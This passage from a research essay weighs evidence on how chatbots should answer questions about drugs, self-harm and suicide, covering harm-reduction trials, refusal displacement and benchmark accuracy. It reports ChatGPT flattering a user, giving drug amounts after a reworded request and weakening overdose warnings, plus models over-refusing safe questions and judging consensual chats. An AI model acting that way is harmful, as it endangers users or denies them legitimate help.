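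The true effect is probably well below this. In Kaner and colleagues' 2018 review, longer and brief interventions differed by only 2 grams of alcohol a week, though the margin of error was more than 40 grams in each direction. Confrontational and client-centred counselling also led to similar drinking overall in Miller's small trial. If better wording achieved a quarter of what a whole brief intervention does, heavy drinkers would cut down by about 5 grams a week, a little over half a British unit, and one extra smoker in every 130 to 400 would quit. The quarter is a guess, but the effect would be small even if it were a half.

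Such an effect could still be worthwhile. One extra quitter per 400 smokers would mean 2,500 per million, and rewording a reply costs almost nothing. But the effect would be hard to detect. Even for a rise in quitting from 4% to 4.5%, which is twice as large, a trial would need about 25,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The upper limit applies only to how much a reply's wording can help. A reply that leads someone to hide their drug use or look for answers somewhere less reliable could leave them worse off than no reply, and trials that compare a helpful conversation with no conversation don't measure that harm.

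The limit also applies to habits, which take months to change. But the person asking about MDMA and alcohol is deciding what to do tonight, and a single factual warning could change that decision. Including the warning probably matters far more than how kindly the chatbot phrases it.

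## Does prescribing an alternative reduce harm, compared with advice on lowering risk?

Telling people to avoid a risky behaviour altogether has usually done little to change what they do. Advice on lowering the risk has worked better, at least in sex education. For drugs, most of the evidence concerns services that provide clean needles or medicine along with the advice. A chatbot can provide only advice, which is sometimes dangerously wrong.

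Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to take MDMA at a party and drink as well. Apart from simply declining, it could reply in three ways:

- "Do this instead": leave the drug at home and have a sober night.
- "Here are some options": take neither, skip the alcohol, or wait until a friend who will stay sober can come.
- "If you do it, this lowers the risk": tell a friend what you have taken, take breaks to cool down, and call emergency services if anyone gets very hot, confused or collapses.

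The first reply prescribes an alternative, the second resembles the menu of options in a brief intervention, and the third is harm reduction. The choice matters most when the person ignores the recommendation. Someone who ignores "leave the drug at home" goes to the party no better informed than before, whereas the third reply might have helped them recognize an emergency.

### What happened when schools taught abstinence

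Abstinence education is probably the best-studied prescribed alternative. From 1998, the US government gave states $50 million a year for programmes that taught young people not to have sex outside marriage. They also had to teach that such sex was likely to cause psychological and physical harm, which came close to adding a moral judgment to the instruction.

Congress authorized a test of the policy. In *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned young people either to be offered one of four programmes or to a comparison group. They surveyed 2,057 of them four to six years later, when their average age was about 16 and a half. The table gives percentages of each group, from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' summary.

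| Survey answer | Offered the programme | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49 | 49 |
| Had sex in the past year, always with a condom | 23 | 23 |
| Had sex in the past year, sometimes with a condom | 17 | 17 |
| Had sex in the past year, never with a condom | 4 | 4 |
| Thought condoms never prevent HIV | 21 | 17 |
| Thought condoms never prevent chlamydia and gonorrhoea | 20 | 14 |
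| Thought condoms never prevent herpes and HPV | 23 | 15 |

The programmes did not delay sex or reduce the number of partners. Among those who had had sex, the average age at first sex was 14.9 in both groups. Trenholm and colleagues also found no significant difference in reported pregnancies, births or sexually transmitted infections. A study of this size could have missed a rise in abstinence of three or four percentage points, but a much larger one is unlikely.

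The programmes didn't lead to more unprotected sex either, though some critics had feared they would. But they left more young people with the false belief that condoms never prevent infections. Teaching only the alternative can leave people misinformed about what to do if they don't follow it.

The comparison group also received sex education, since schools in Miami and Milwaukee already taught a good deal of it. The programmes started when children were in grades 3 to 8, years before many of them had to make decisions about sex. A chatbot's advice reaches someone already planning to act, which might make it more useful or might mean it comes too late.

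An abstinence programme without the moral message has done better. In a 2010 trial with 662 African American pupils, Jemmott and colleagues tested an eight-hour course that encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready, rather than until marriage, and did not disparage condoms. Two years later, about a third of those who took it had started having sex, compared with nearly half of those who took a course on general health. So a prescribed alternative can work, at least when teachers have hours to explain it and let pupils practise, which a reply like "Have a sober night instead" doesn't offer.

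### Adding advice for people who don't abstain

Comprehensive sex education usually presents abstinence as the safest choice, then explains condoms and contraception for those who have sex anyway. A chatbot follows the same pattern when it says it is safest not to mix MDMA and alcohol, then explains how to lower the risk.

In a 2012 review for the US Community Preventive Services Task Force, Chin and colleagues analysed 66 studies of comprehensive programmes and 23 of abstinence education. Young people in the comprehensive programmes reported less sexual activity and less unprotected sex, and had about 30% fewer sexually transmitted infections. They also had about 10% fewer pregnancies, but that difference could be due to chance. The results for abstinence education varied too much for the reviewers to draw a conclusion.

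Later reviews mostly agree. *What is best practice in sex and relationship education?* (2017) covered 37 systematic reviews of 224 studies and found more support for comprehensive programmes than for abstinence-only ones. *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Fonner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) found that pupils who had received sex education were more likely to use condoms and less likely to start having sex during the study.

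The main dissenters are Weed and Ericksen. According to *Development of Contextually-relevant Sexuality Education*, they analysed 60 studies of school programmes and found that comprehensive education had not reduced pregnancy or infection, or increased condom use, 12 months after the programmes ended. They also found harmful effects, such as earlier sex, in several studies. Their institute has long favoured abstinence education, but checking results after 12 months is reasonable, because many studies follow pupils for only a few months and early gains may fade.

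Some writers also overstate the case against abstinence education. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, a study of chatbots' safety advice, say that teaching abstinence instead of sexual health leads to more teenage pregnancies. One of the studies they cite, by Mark and Wu (2022), found that teenage birth rates fell by about 3% in some American counties when federal money paid for more comprehensive programmes. That supports comprehensive education, but it doesn't show that abstinence lessons increase teenage pregnancies.

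### Needles, naloxone and drug checking

For people who use drugs, the evidence is mostly about services. Crossin, Ryder and colleagues (2026) assessed these services for New Zealand's Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission in *Alcohol and Other Drug harm reduction literature review*. They rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard scale from very low to high.

| Service | What people receive | Main finding | Certainty |
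|---|---|---|---|
| Needle and syringe programmes | Sterile equipment, often with advice and testing | Fewer HIV and hepatitis infections | Very low to moderate |
| Take-home naloxone | A medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, usually with training | Fewer deaths from opioids | Mostly low or very low |
| Drug checking | An analysis of the person's own drug, with advice | People change their plans and behaviour when the result is unexpected | Mostly low to moderate |

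These ratings are probably lower than the services deserve. GRADE starts observational studies at a low rating, and researchers can't ethically withhold naloxone from a comparison group, since it is known to reverse overdoses. It is still uncertain how many deaths a programme prevents. One study that Crossin and colleagues cite found that every 10,000 naloxone kits in circulation were associated with a 24% fall in opioid deaths, but the drug supply or access to treatment may have changed over the same period.

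Most of the benefit of the first two services probably comes from the supplies. Someone who knows that sharing needles spreads hepatitis still needs a clean needle, and someone who recognizes an overdose still needs the medication to reverse it. A chatbot can tell people where to get these supplies, and that may be the most valuable part of its reply.

Drug checking is closer to what a chatbot does because it mainly provides information. But drug checking identifies what is in the drug someone is about to take. A chatbot can only describe what MDMA normally does, and the pill may contain something else. Crossin and colleagues also cite a review of 51 studies, which concluded that drug checking influences behaviour most when staff give personal advice.

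A 2007 trial by Garfein and colleagues gives a better idea of what education can do by itself. They randomly assigned 854 young people who injected drugs either to six sessions of training in safer injecting and in teaching it to others, or to sessions of watching and discussing videos. Six months later, risky injecting had fallen 29% more in the training group, but the rate of new hepatitis C infections did not differ clearly between the groups. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and hepatitis C spreads so easily that people may catch it from only a few lapses.

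Sex education is more encouraging, because it seems to reduce infections even though it is mainly teaching. Condoms are also easy to buy, so pupils could act on what they had learned. Information may therefore work best when people can act on it immediately with what they already have. Much of the advice about MDMA and alcohol is of this kind, since skipping a drink and telling a friend require no special supplies.

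### Does this advice encourage people to take risks?

Two reviews found no support for the common objection that making a behaviour safer makes people do more of it. Crossin and colleagues describe a review of seven studies that looked for this effect with take-home naloxone. None found an increase in drug use, and some found that people used opioids less often. In Chin's review, young people who learned about condoms were less sexually active than those who did not.

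Some economists have found less favorable results by comparing places before and after a policy changed. Doleac and Mukherjee found that American laws widening access to naloxone were followed by more opioid-related emergency visits and no overall fall in deaths, though Rees and colleagues, studying similar laws, found that deaths fell by about 10%. Packham (2022) found that new needle exchanges reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but were followed by more opioid deaths. Fentanyl, a very strong opioid, reached different places at different times, which can distort such comparisons, so they can't settle the matter, but they are a reason not to dismiss the objection.

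All of these studies tested services or lessons, not a few sentences from a chatbot. A warning about overheating seems less likely than an overdose antidote to encourage drug use, because it offers less protection. But a chatbot's tone could encourage use if it tries to please its users and congratulates them on their plans, which staff at a needle exchange don't normally do.

### Substitutes for self-injury

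People who self-injure are often advised to do something else when they feel the urge, such as exercise, listen to music or contact a friend. Some lists of alternatives also include activities meant to imitate the sensation of self-injury without causing damage.

In a 2020 study, Wadman and colleagues used a survey and interviews to ask young people who had self-harmed about such substitutes. Many found them of limited use, and the paper's title quotes one view, *"These Things Don't Work."* Some said a substitute had helped them get through a particular moment. These are opinions, and people for whom a substitute worked well may no longer feel they have much to say about self-harm.

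In a larger and more rigorous test of a related idea, Dobias and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 565 adolescents who had recently hurt themselves to a half-hour online exercise about coping without self-harm, or to one that encouraged them to share their feelings. Immediately afterwards, the first group hated themselves less and had a stronger desire to stop. Three months later, the two groups had injured themselves about equally often.

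Substitutes may do more as part of treatment. Dialectical behaviour therapy teaches people to tolerate distress, among many other skills. A 2018 trial by McCauley and colleagues compared it with supportive therapy in 173 adolescents at high risk of suicide. Those who received dialectical behaviour therapy harmed themselves less by the end of six months, but the advantage had faded by a year. The trial tested the whole treatment, with a therapist and regular sessions, so it can't show that the substitutes caused the improvement.

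Advice on lowering risk is harder to justify for self-harm than for drug use. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence accepts it for some people who can't yet stop, but only as part of ongoing care. A clinician giving it knows the patient's history and can follow up. A chatbot can instead ask what set off the urge, help the person get away from anything they might use to hurt themselves, and suggest treating any wound or getting medical help. If it offers a substitute, it should ask what has helped before, since some users found generic wellness suggestions insensitive.

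### How good are chatbots at drug-safety advice?

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask. There were 1,638 yes-or-no questions about safety, 372 that asked for a number, such as an amount or how long an effect lasts, and 150 that asked how risky it is to combine two substances. The correct answers came from four harm-reduction sources.

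Ten of the 11 models gave a usable reply to more than 95% of the questions. The exception, Google's Gemma 3, mostly returned blank replies to questions that asked for a number. But Wang and colleagues had told the models what kind of question they would get and how to format the answer, so an ordinary chatbot with its own safety rules might refuse more often.

Accuracy was a bigger problem. The best model got 88.8% of the yes-or-no questions right. On numerical questions, models often got fewer than 60% right, even with some margin of error allowed. They usually exaggerated the danger of drug combinations but occasionally understated it badly. OpenAI's o4-mini answered that ketamine with opioids could be low-risk under medical supervision, but according to the reference source, the combination is dangerous because an unconscious person can choke on vomit.

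Most mistakes on the yes-or-no questions were on the side of caution. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 made about 197 mistakes. In about 174 of them, it called something unsafe that was acceptable according to the sources, and in about 23 it did the reverse. OpenBio, a model specialized for medicine, answered "no" to most questions and scored only 59%.

Giving the models relevant passages from the harm-reduction sources helped most of them. GPT-4.1 rose from 88% to 93% on the yes-or-no questions, and three others reached about 95%. These gains arose partly because the test questions came from the same kind of material. The passages also removed the worst underestimates of combined risks, though slight underestimates became more common. Newer models probably know more about drugs, but a system that looks up a trusted source still seems safer than one that relies on memory.

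Chatbots may also misjudge the risk and prescribe alternatives to people who don't need them. Prosser and Edwards showed six models from 2023 and 2024 eight real online conversations, none of which involved grooming, and asked whether a participant was at risk and what they should do. The models often identified danger anyway, especially when the question mentioned grooming, and some of the advice was judgmental and controlling. Claude 3 Opus sometimes condemned explicit conversations between adults even after identifying them as consensual.

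### A death after months of drug advice

The case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian who died in May 2025, shows how advice that resembles harm reduction can go wrong. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes 18 months of his conversations, which his mother supplied.

In November 2023, Nelson asked how much kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, would give him a strong high, and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused and referred him to a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

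Over time, ChatGPT went from refusing to giving specific advice. In February 2025, it told him that combining a high dose of Xanax, a sedative, with cannabis was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested how much to take. It also helped him plan stronger experiences with cough syrup and recommended a playlist. When he proposed taking more next time, it praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

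Two weeks before Nelson's death, someone using his account told ChatGPT that he had taken a huge overdose. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help, but its warnings weakened over the ten-hour conversation. When Nelson said he had blurred vision and did not want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT told him the blurred vision was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

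On the night he died, Nelson had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't had other depressants such as alcohol. Then it gave an amount. He had been drinking, and the toxicology report attributed his death to combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom.

Accounts of that last exchange differ. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* says ChatGPT called the mixture safe, but the messages SFGATE quoted include a warning. In their May 2026 lawsuit, his parents alleged more narrowly that ChatGPT described the mixture as risky but never as deadly, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. OpenAI has said he used an older version that is no longer public, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*.

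Nobody can tell whether Nelson would have lived if ChatGPT had kept refusing. He was already using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression, and he did not follow the warning about alcohol. He may also have taken a stronger substance related to kratom. But the chatbot's advice was still poor. It made the safety of Xanax depend on whether he had been drinking, yet the published messages don't show that it asked him. A harm-reduction worker would have told him not to take another depressant, asked what else he had taken, and explained when to call an ambulance.

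His trust in ChatGPT made these mistakes more dangerous. According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), the complaint says he once told his mother that ChatGPT had access to "everything on the Internet" and so had to be right. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* adds that a chatbot gains trust by sounding like a friend, as ChatGPT did when it copied his tone for hours.

### What does a wrong answer cost?

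Over-cautious answers also do harm, though it is harder to notice. Someone who knows from experience that a warning is exaggerated may ignore the next one, even if it is accurate. A refusal leaves the person with whatever they already believed. Companies have more reason to fear a fatal mistake, which leaves a chat log and a grieving family, than these harms, which are spread over many conversations.

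In HRIPBench, GPT-4.1 gave wrong approval in about 23 of the roughly 850 yes-or-no questions about things that the sources considered unsafe, or 2.7%. At that rate, if 1,000 people each asked about something unsafe, about 27 would get false reassurance and 973 would get a correct warning. Suppose all 27 then took a risk they would otherwise have avoided. By this rough estimate, answering would still prevent more risky acts than it caused if the warnings stopped just 3% of the other 973 people from taking the risk.

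This calculation favours answering, but only with plain warnings, such as that two drugs are dangerous together. It assumes that the questions the chatbot gets wrong are no more dangerous than the average question, and that the chatbot does as well in a long conversation as in a one-line test. It doesn't support telling people how much of a drug to take, because the models got so many of the numbers wrong, and a wrong number can kill someone who follows it exactly.

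Chatbots also need to separate advice that lowers the danger, such as having someone sober present, from advice that improves the high, such as a plan for stronger hallucinations. Much of what ChatGPT told Nelson was of the second kind, even when it used the language of harm reduction, and careful wording does not make such advice safer.

Sometimes the safest version of a plan depends on care that a chatbot can't give. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy. ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs and helped her gradually reduce a medicine that controlled her seizures. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI. Doctors said that what she did was unsafe, though reducing a drug gradually can sound like harm reduction because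 stopping suddenly is often worse. A patient who wants to come off such a medicine needs a clinician to decide whether to try it and to watch for seizures. For her, "talk to your neurologist before changing anything" was the advice on lowering risk, and ChatGPT could have helped by asking why she wanted to stop and drafting the message to her doctor.

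## Does a bare refusal stop people or send them to worse sources?

A refusal keeps a chatbot from giving dangerous help, but the person can still look for it elsewhere. Restrictions in other fields have had mixed results. Physical barriers have prevented suicides at the sites that have them, while a change to a widely misused painkiller seems to have pushed many people towards heroin. The effect of a chatbot's refusal depends on how many refused users go elsewhere and what they find there, and the main studies of chatbot refusals have measured neither.

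### When does refusing do more harm than answering?

A simple model helps to show what researchers would need to know. Suppose that a share *d* of refused users go to another source, where they face an average harm of *w*. The rest stop looking and face an average harm of *s*. If the chatbot had answered, the average harm would have been *a*. Refusing then does less harm than answering when

*d* × *w* + (1 − *d*) × *s* < *a*

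In this invented example, *a* is 2, *s* is 1 and *w* is 5, so the other source is much worse than the chatbot and giving up is the safest outcome. Answering 1,000 people would cause 2,000 units of harm.

| Share who go elsewhere | Harm from refusing 1,000 people | Compared with answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | Better |
| 10% | 1,400 | Better |
| 25% | 2,000 | The same |
| 40% | 2,600 | Worse |

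The break-even share is (*a* − *s*) ÷ (*w* − *s*), which is 25% here. It falls to 10% if the other source's harm is 11 and rises to 50% if that harm is 3.

In the model, if giving up is safer than getting an answer, refusing can do more harm than answering only when the user's other source is worse than the chatbot would have been. This holds however many people leave. So it isn't enough to argue, as people often do, that a chatbot might as well answer because the user will find the information anyway.

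A refusal can also do harm even when nobody turns to another source (*d* = 0). If an answer would have made the person safer, as a plain warning about mixing MDMA and alcohol might, then *a* is smaller than *s* and refusing is a mistake.

The average for *w* can hide large differences between sources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of those who leave go to another mainstream chatbot (harm 2), 30% find a good health website (harm 1) and 10% end up on a forum that encourages them (harm 20). The average harm is 3.5, and more than half of it comes from the forum. A developer might therefore do more good by keeping a few people away from the worst sources than by keeping everyone in the conversation.

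The style of a refusal could change the result too. If a bare decline sent 30% of people elsewhere, the average harm in the first example would be 2.2, which is worse than answering. If a refusal with a reason and a useful alternative sent only 20% elsewhere, the average harm would be 1.8, which is better than answering. Such a difference is plausible because people in experiments said they were least willing to return to a chatbot that gave a bare decline, but their answers don't show where they would go instead.

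### Barriers that prevent suicide

Research on means restriction, which makes it harder for suicidal people to reach or obtain what they might use, offers the best evidence that blocking one route can save lives. Critics have long objected that determined people will go somewhere else. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection by combining 16 studies of public places where many people had died by suicide.

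Where restricting access was the only measure, suicides at the protected places fell by 91%. At other places of the same type, the estimated change was a 1% fall, both nearby (with a margin of error from a 28% fall to a 38% rise) and further away. At places of a different or unspecified type, the estimate was a 19% rise, with a margin of error from a 10% fall to a 58% rise.

Most people do not seem to have moved to another place, despite that 19% rise. The other places had about 12 suicides a year in each study before the barriers went up, compared with about five at the protected places, so a 19% rise would cancel roughly half of the benefit. But total suicides by the same method fell by 23%, or about five a year, and they should have fallen by much less if half of the people had gone to another place and used the same method. These estimates are rough because not every study reported every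 figure. Too and colleagues also couldn't adjust for population growth, which would make displacement look larger than it was.

There was no clear change in suicides by other methods or in suicides overall. The barriers may still have saved lives. If the method accounts for 5% of all suicides, a 23% fall in it would lower the total by only about 1%, which is well within the total's margin of error of about 15% in each direction.

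An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found a less favourable result, a 44% rise at nearby places. That result depended heavily on data from one Canadian city, where the apparent rise at other places disappeared when researchers followed the figures for longer.

Other kinds of restriction have had more varied results. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reviews covering 179 studies and found that several measures were followed by fewer suicides. It rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality, partly because many had no protocol registered in advance. One of the stronger reviews, by Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), covered 62 studies from 26 countries and found no equivalent shift to other methods overall. Yet for one measure in that review, suicides by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries, fell in two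 and stayed the same in three. Some of those rises may have had other causes, but substitution can't be ruled out everywhere.

Too and colleagues suggest that people may choose a place because it is well known or means something to them, and may not know of another. A suicidal crisis can also pass while someone looks for an alternative. Both explanations make a chatbot's refusal look weaker than a barrier, because a user who is refused knows there are other websites and can reach them in seconds. The research still supports refusing to discuss suicide methods, since even a short delay may help, and the chatbot can use that time to talk with the person about how they will stay safe. It doesn't show that refusals prevent as many deaths as barriers do.

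### Threats, offers of help and appeals to conscience

The closest experiments to an on-screen refusal come from efforts to stop people looking for sexual images of children. Researchers can't lawfully or ethically offer such material, so Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) used a legal substitute in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*. They built a working bodybuilding website and ran an advertisement there for a fake pornography site that claimed to show women who were only just adults.

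Of the 419 people who clicked on the advertisement, some went straight to the fake site's entrance page and the others first saw one of four warnings, chosen at random. The researchers counted how many then tried to enter. Nobody could get past the page, which said the site was down for maintenance. The participants did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

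According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, all four warnings began by saying that the women might look younger than they were. Two then threatened consequences, one saying that police might trace visitors and the other that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The remaining two described harm, one to viewers, who might become attracted to children, and the other to the women, who might suffer lasting distress.

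Two further trials used the same approach. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) tested warnings on 528 people who tried to reach a fake site for swapping sexual pictures of women. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a threat with messages that pointed 474 young men towards confidential help. The table combines the three trials. Percentages marked "about" are converted from odds ratios because the researchers' summaries did not include all the percentages.

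| Trial | What people saw | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| First | No warning | 73% |
| First | Warning of possible illegality and arrest | 48% |
| First | Warning that police can trace visitors | About 51% |
| First | Warnings of harm to viewers or to the women | Between about 51% and 62% |
| Second | No warning | 60% |
| Second | Warning that sharing such images is a crime | 43% |
| Second | The same warning with an animation of an arrest | 38% |
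| Third | No warning | About 73% |
| Third | Threat with an image | About 35% |
| Third | Offer of help | About 40% |
| Third | Offer of help with an image | About 47% |

Threats deterred people most in the first and third trials, but not by much. In the first, the strongest threat beat the weakest harm message by 14 percentage points, which could be due to chance in groups this small. In the third, the threat beat the plain offer of help by about 5 points, well within the margin of error. An offer of help therefore seems to deter people nearly as well as a threat, which may reassure anyone who worries that a kind message will look like permission.

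None of the messages told visitors that they were bad people or that what they were doing was wrong, so the results provide no evidence about condemnation. The closest to a moral appeal was the sentence about the women's distress. It was one of the two that did worst, which is weak evidence against appeals to conscience.

The interruption itself may have caused part of the effect. The comparison groups saw no extra page, so the trials can't separate the effect of the warnings' content from that of the brief pause. Showing another group a neutral page would have settled this. If a pause is enough, a bare refusal might deter people about as well as a carefully worded one.

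Threats also suit this setting better than most chatbot conversations, so the results on threats apply mainly to people who want to harm others. Someone looking for illegal images has good reason to fear the police, and the public reasonably wants them to. But fear of the police already keeps some suicidal people from calling crisis lines, so a chatbot that mentioned arrest to someone using drugs or thinking about suicide might stop them from asking for help.

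All three trials also measured one click on one website, so the researchers could not tell whether men who turned back then searched elsewhere. The visitors had come to read about bodybuilding and clicked on an advertisement, so many were probably curious rather than determined, and determined people may behave differently. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most of the offenders interviewed had never seen a warning, and those who had seen one online said they ignored it, closed the page or clicked back. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." These interviews don't contradict the trials, because a study of offenders could not include people whom a warning had stopped from offending.

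### A refusal shown 2.8 million times

Pornhub's British website has tested something closer to a chatbot's refusal. Since February 2021, anyone who searches the site for a term associated with sexual images of children has seen a warning that the search is banned, along with the name of a helpline, Stop It Now. In March 2022, the site added a simple chatbot to the warning page to encourage people to use the helpline. The chatbot used prewritten replies, and about 80% of the people who responded to it clicked its buttons instead of typing.

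Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that these searches became less common between July 2021 and August 2023. Comparing the same month in three years gives some idea of what the chatbot contributed:

| Month | What people saw | Banned searches per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning page | 1.01 |
| July 2022 | Warning page and chatbot | 0.80 |
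| July 2023 | Warning page, chatbot switched off | 0.88 |

The rise when the chatbot was turned off suggests the chatbot had some effect. But this was not a randomized trial, and the partners had changed the wording of the warning twice in the weeks before. No figures exist from before the first warning, so nobody can tell how much effect the warning page itself had.

The evaluation's most quoted finding is that 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call the people in these sessions the "desist" group. The label is too generous, because people who would have made only one such search anyway look the same in the data. Only a comparison with people who saw no warning could show how many stopped because of the warning.

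Some may also have continued elsewhere. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that a person could have learned that Pornhub didn't have the material and gone to a site that did. In *Chatbots and warning messages*, an account by the charity that runs the helpline, Smith (2024) accepts that the chatbot may have pushed some people to other sites, but points out that many users stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos. That is weak evidence against displacement, since a person can watch a legal video and search elsewhere later.

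Very few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and 1,656 people asked it for more information, or one for every 1,700 appearances. It led to 490 visits to the helpline's website. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that seemed to result from the warning or the chatbot, one for every 41,000 appearances. The rate per person must be higher, though still tiny, because the same people often saw the chatbot many times and some may have called without mentioning it.

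The helpline's opening hours probably didn't help, because people used the chatbot most at about ten in the evening, and the helpline closed at nine or earlier and did not open at weekends. Referring someone to a closed service leaves them no better off than a bare refusal would, and slightly worse off if they had worked up the courage to call.

The calls also show that a refusal can distress people. Some callers panicked because they thought the police would come for them. Smith describes a married father who said he had searched only for legal pornography. Days after seeing the warning, he was still so anxious that he had trouble sleeping and eating. He also stopped watching pornography, told the helpline which words he had used and decided to talk to his wife. His case counts as both a success and a harm. Other callers only asked how to get rid of the warning, and became angry when the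 staff couldn't remove it.

### From painkillers to heroin

The best-known case of displacement began in August 2010, when the maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. People misused OxyContin less, but *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and climbed fastest in areas where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easiest to get. The paper estimated that the change led to one additional heroin death for each opioid death it prevented.

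*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states and reached a similar conclusion. The states where people had misused OxyContin most saw the largest fall in its misuse and the largest rise in heroin deaths. That pattern would be less likely if heroin had spread for unrelated reasons.

The pattern could still have other causes. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse had many people dependent on opioids, who would have been likely to buy cheap heroin anyway. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on cause as limited and mixed, and cites research that dates the move to heroin before 2010. The reformulation probably sped up a change that had already begun. It may also have kept some people from becoming dependent, a benefit that would take years to appear in the death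 figures.

In terms of the model, Evans and colleagues' result means that refusing and answering were equally harmful. This could happen even if most people didn't switch to heroin. In an invented example where heroin is five times as deadly as the old OxyContin and people who give up face no risk, one person in five switching would cancel the benefit. Even a small amount of displacement therefore matters when the alternative is very dangerous.

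The contrast with suicide barriers probably has two causes. A suicidal crisis may pass, but someone dependent on opioids needs them again the next day. Heroin was also for sale in many places where people had been misusing OxyContin. Chatbot users always have another source nearby, so how often refusals send them elsewhere may depend mostly on how long their need lasts. If so, someone idly curious about a drug will often drop the question, while someone who is dependent, in pain or deep in an eating disorder will keep looking.

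### Banned words and banned communities

Social media companies have tried to block harmful communities in ways that resemble a chatbot's refusal. In 2012, Instagram stopped people from searching for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users got around the restrictions by misspelling the banned words, with more elaborate misspellings over time. Posts with the altered hashtags attracted 15–30% more participation and support, and the other hashtags used with them contained more self-harm and other toxic content.

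The study shows that people will rephrase a blocked request when their need is strong enough, and that a filter based on words encourages this. It doesn't show that the ban made anyone more ill. The people who invented new spellings may have been the most committed from the start, and the ban may have separated them from the others without changing them. The study also provides little evidence about users who lost interest when their search failed, because they left no posts to study.

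Bans can also send people to places with less moderation. After Reddit closed a forum where users discussed suicide, some of them moved to a separate website that had no large company to moderate it. In 2021, *New York Times* reporters reported dozens of deaths among people who had spent time there. The website was probably much worse than the Reddit forum for those who moved. But nobody counted how many of the forum's members stayed away from the new site, or how many other Reddit users would have found the forum if it had stayed open, so the case can't show whether the ban did more harm than good.

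Studies of bans on online communities have tried to measure whether people stop or go elsewhere. After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, more of their members than expected stopped using the site, according to a 2017 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they joined did not become noticeably more hateful. The researchers could not follow the people who left. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one, the remaining users became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalization.

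These results fit the model well. The share of people who moved was far below 100%, but those who did move sometimes ended up somewhere worse. The results also show a benefit that the model leaves out, which is that a smaller and more obscure community recruits fewer people. A chatbot's refusal doesn't reduce recruitment in this way, because the conversation is private.

A ban also takes away a group of people who encourage one another, which may be hard to rebuild. A chatbot user who is refused loses only one answer, so they probably turn to another source more readily, though they are perhaps also less likely to end up somewhere extreme.

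### What do refused chatbot users do next?

A refused user who doesn't give up can rephrase the request, try another chatbot, or look for a source with no restrictions. Individual cases show that people do the first two.

After a chatbot refused his question about Xanax and cannabis, Sam Nelson reworded it, and the same chatbot gave him worse advice than a careful first answer would have contained. Refusing one message therefore achieves little if the chatbot will answer a slightly different one.

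One woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after getting replies she found insulting. She used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as mental health support, and had asked it about ritual uses of a prayer. It replied that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do, and at other times offered to talk about fiction instead. She said Gemini couldn't go as deep as she wanted but "could guide me somehow".

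Her move was displacement, but it probably did no harm, because her request was harmless and she took it to another mainstream product with its own safety rules. Cases like hers are a reason not to count every switch as a failure. A company may still lose business when users switch, which gives it a commercial motive, unrelated to safety, to refuse less often.

Tang and colleagues don't say how common switching is, and too few of their participants had been refused for a count to mean much. But they found that users often turned to a chatbot because they distrusted professional care or couldn't get it, so people who are sent back to that care and don't switch may end up with no help. The woman who used a chatbot to cope with a disability said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a full social calendar and would leave her "more alone and more sad". For people like her, *s* is not close to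 zero, and a company that assumed it was would overestimate the benefit of refusing.

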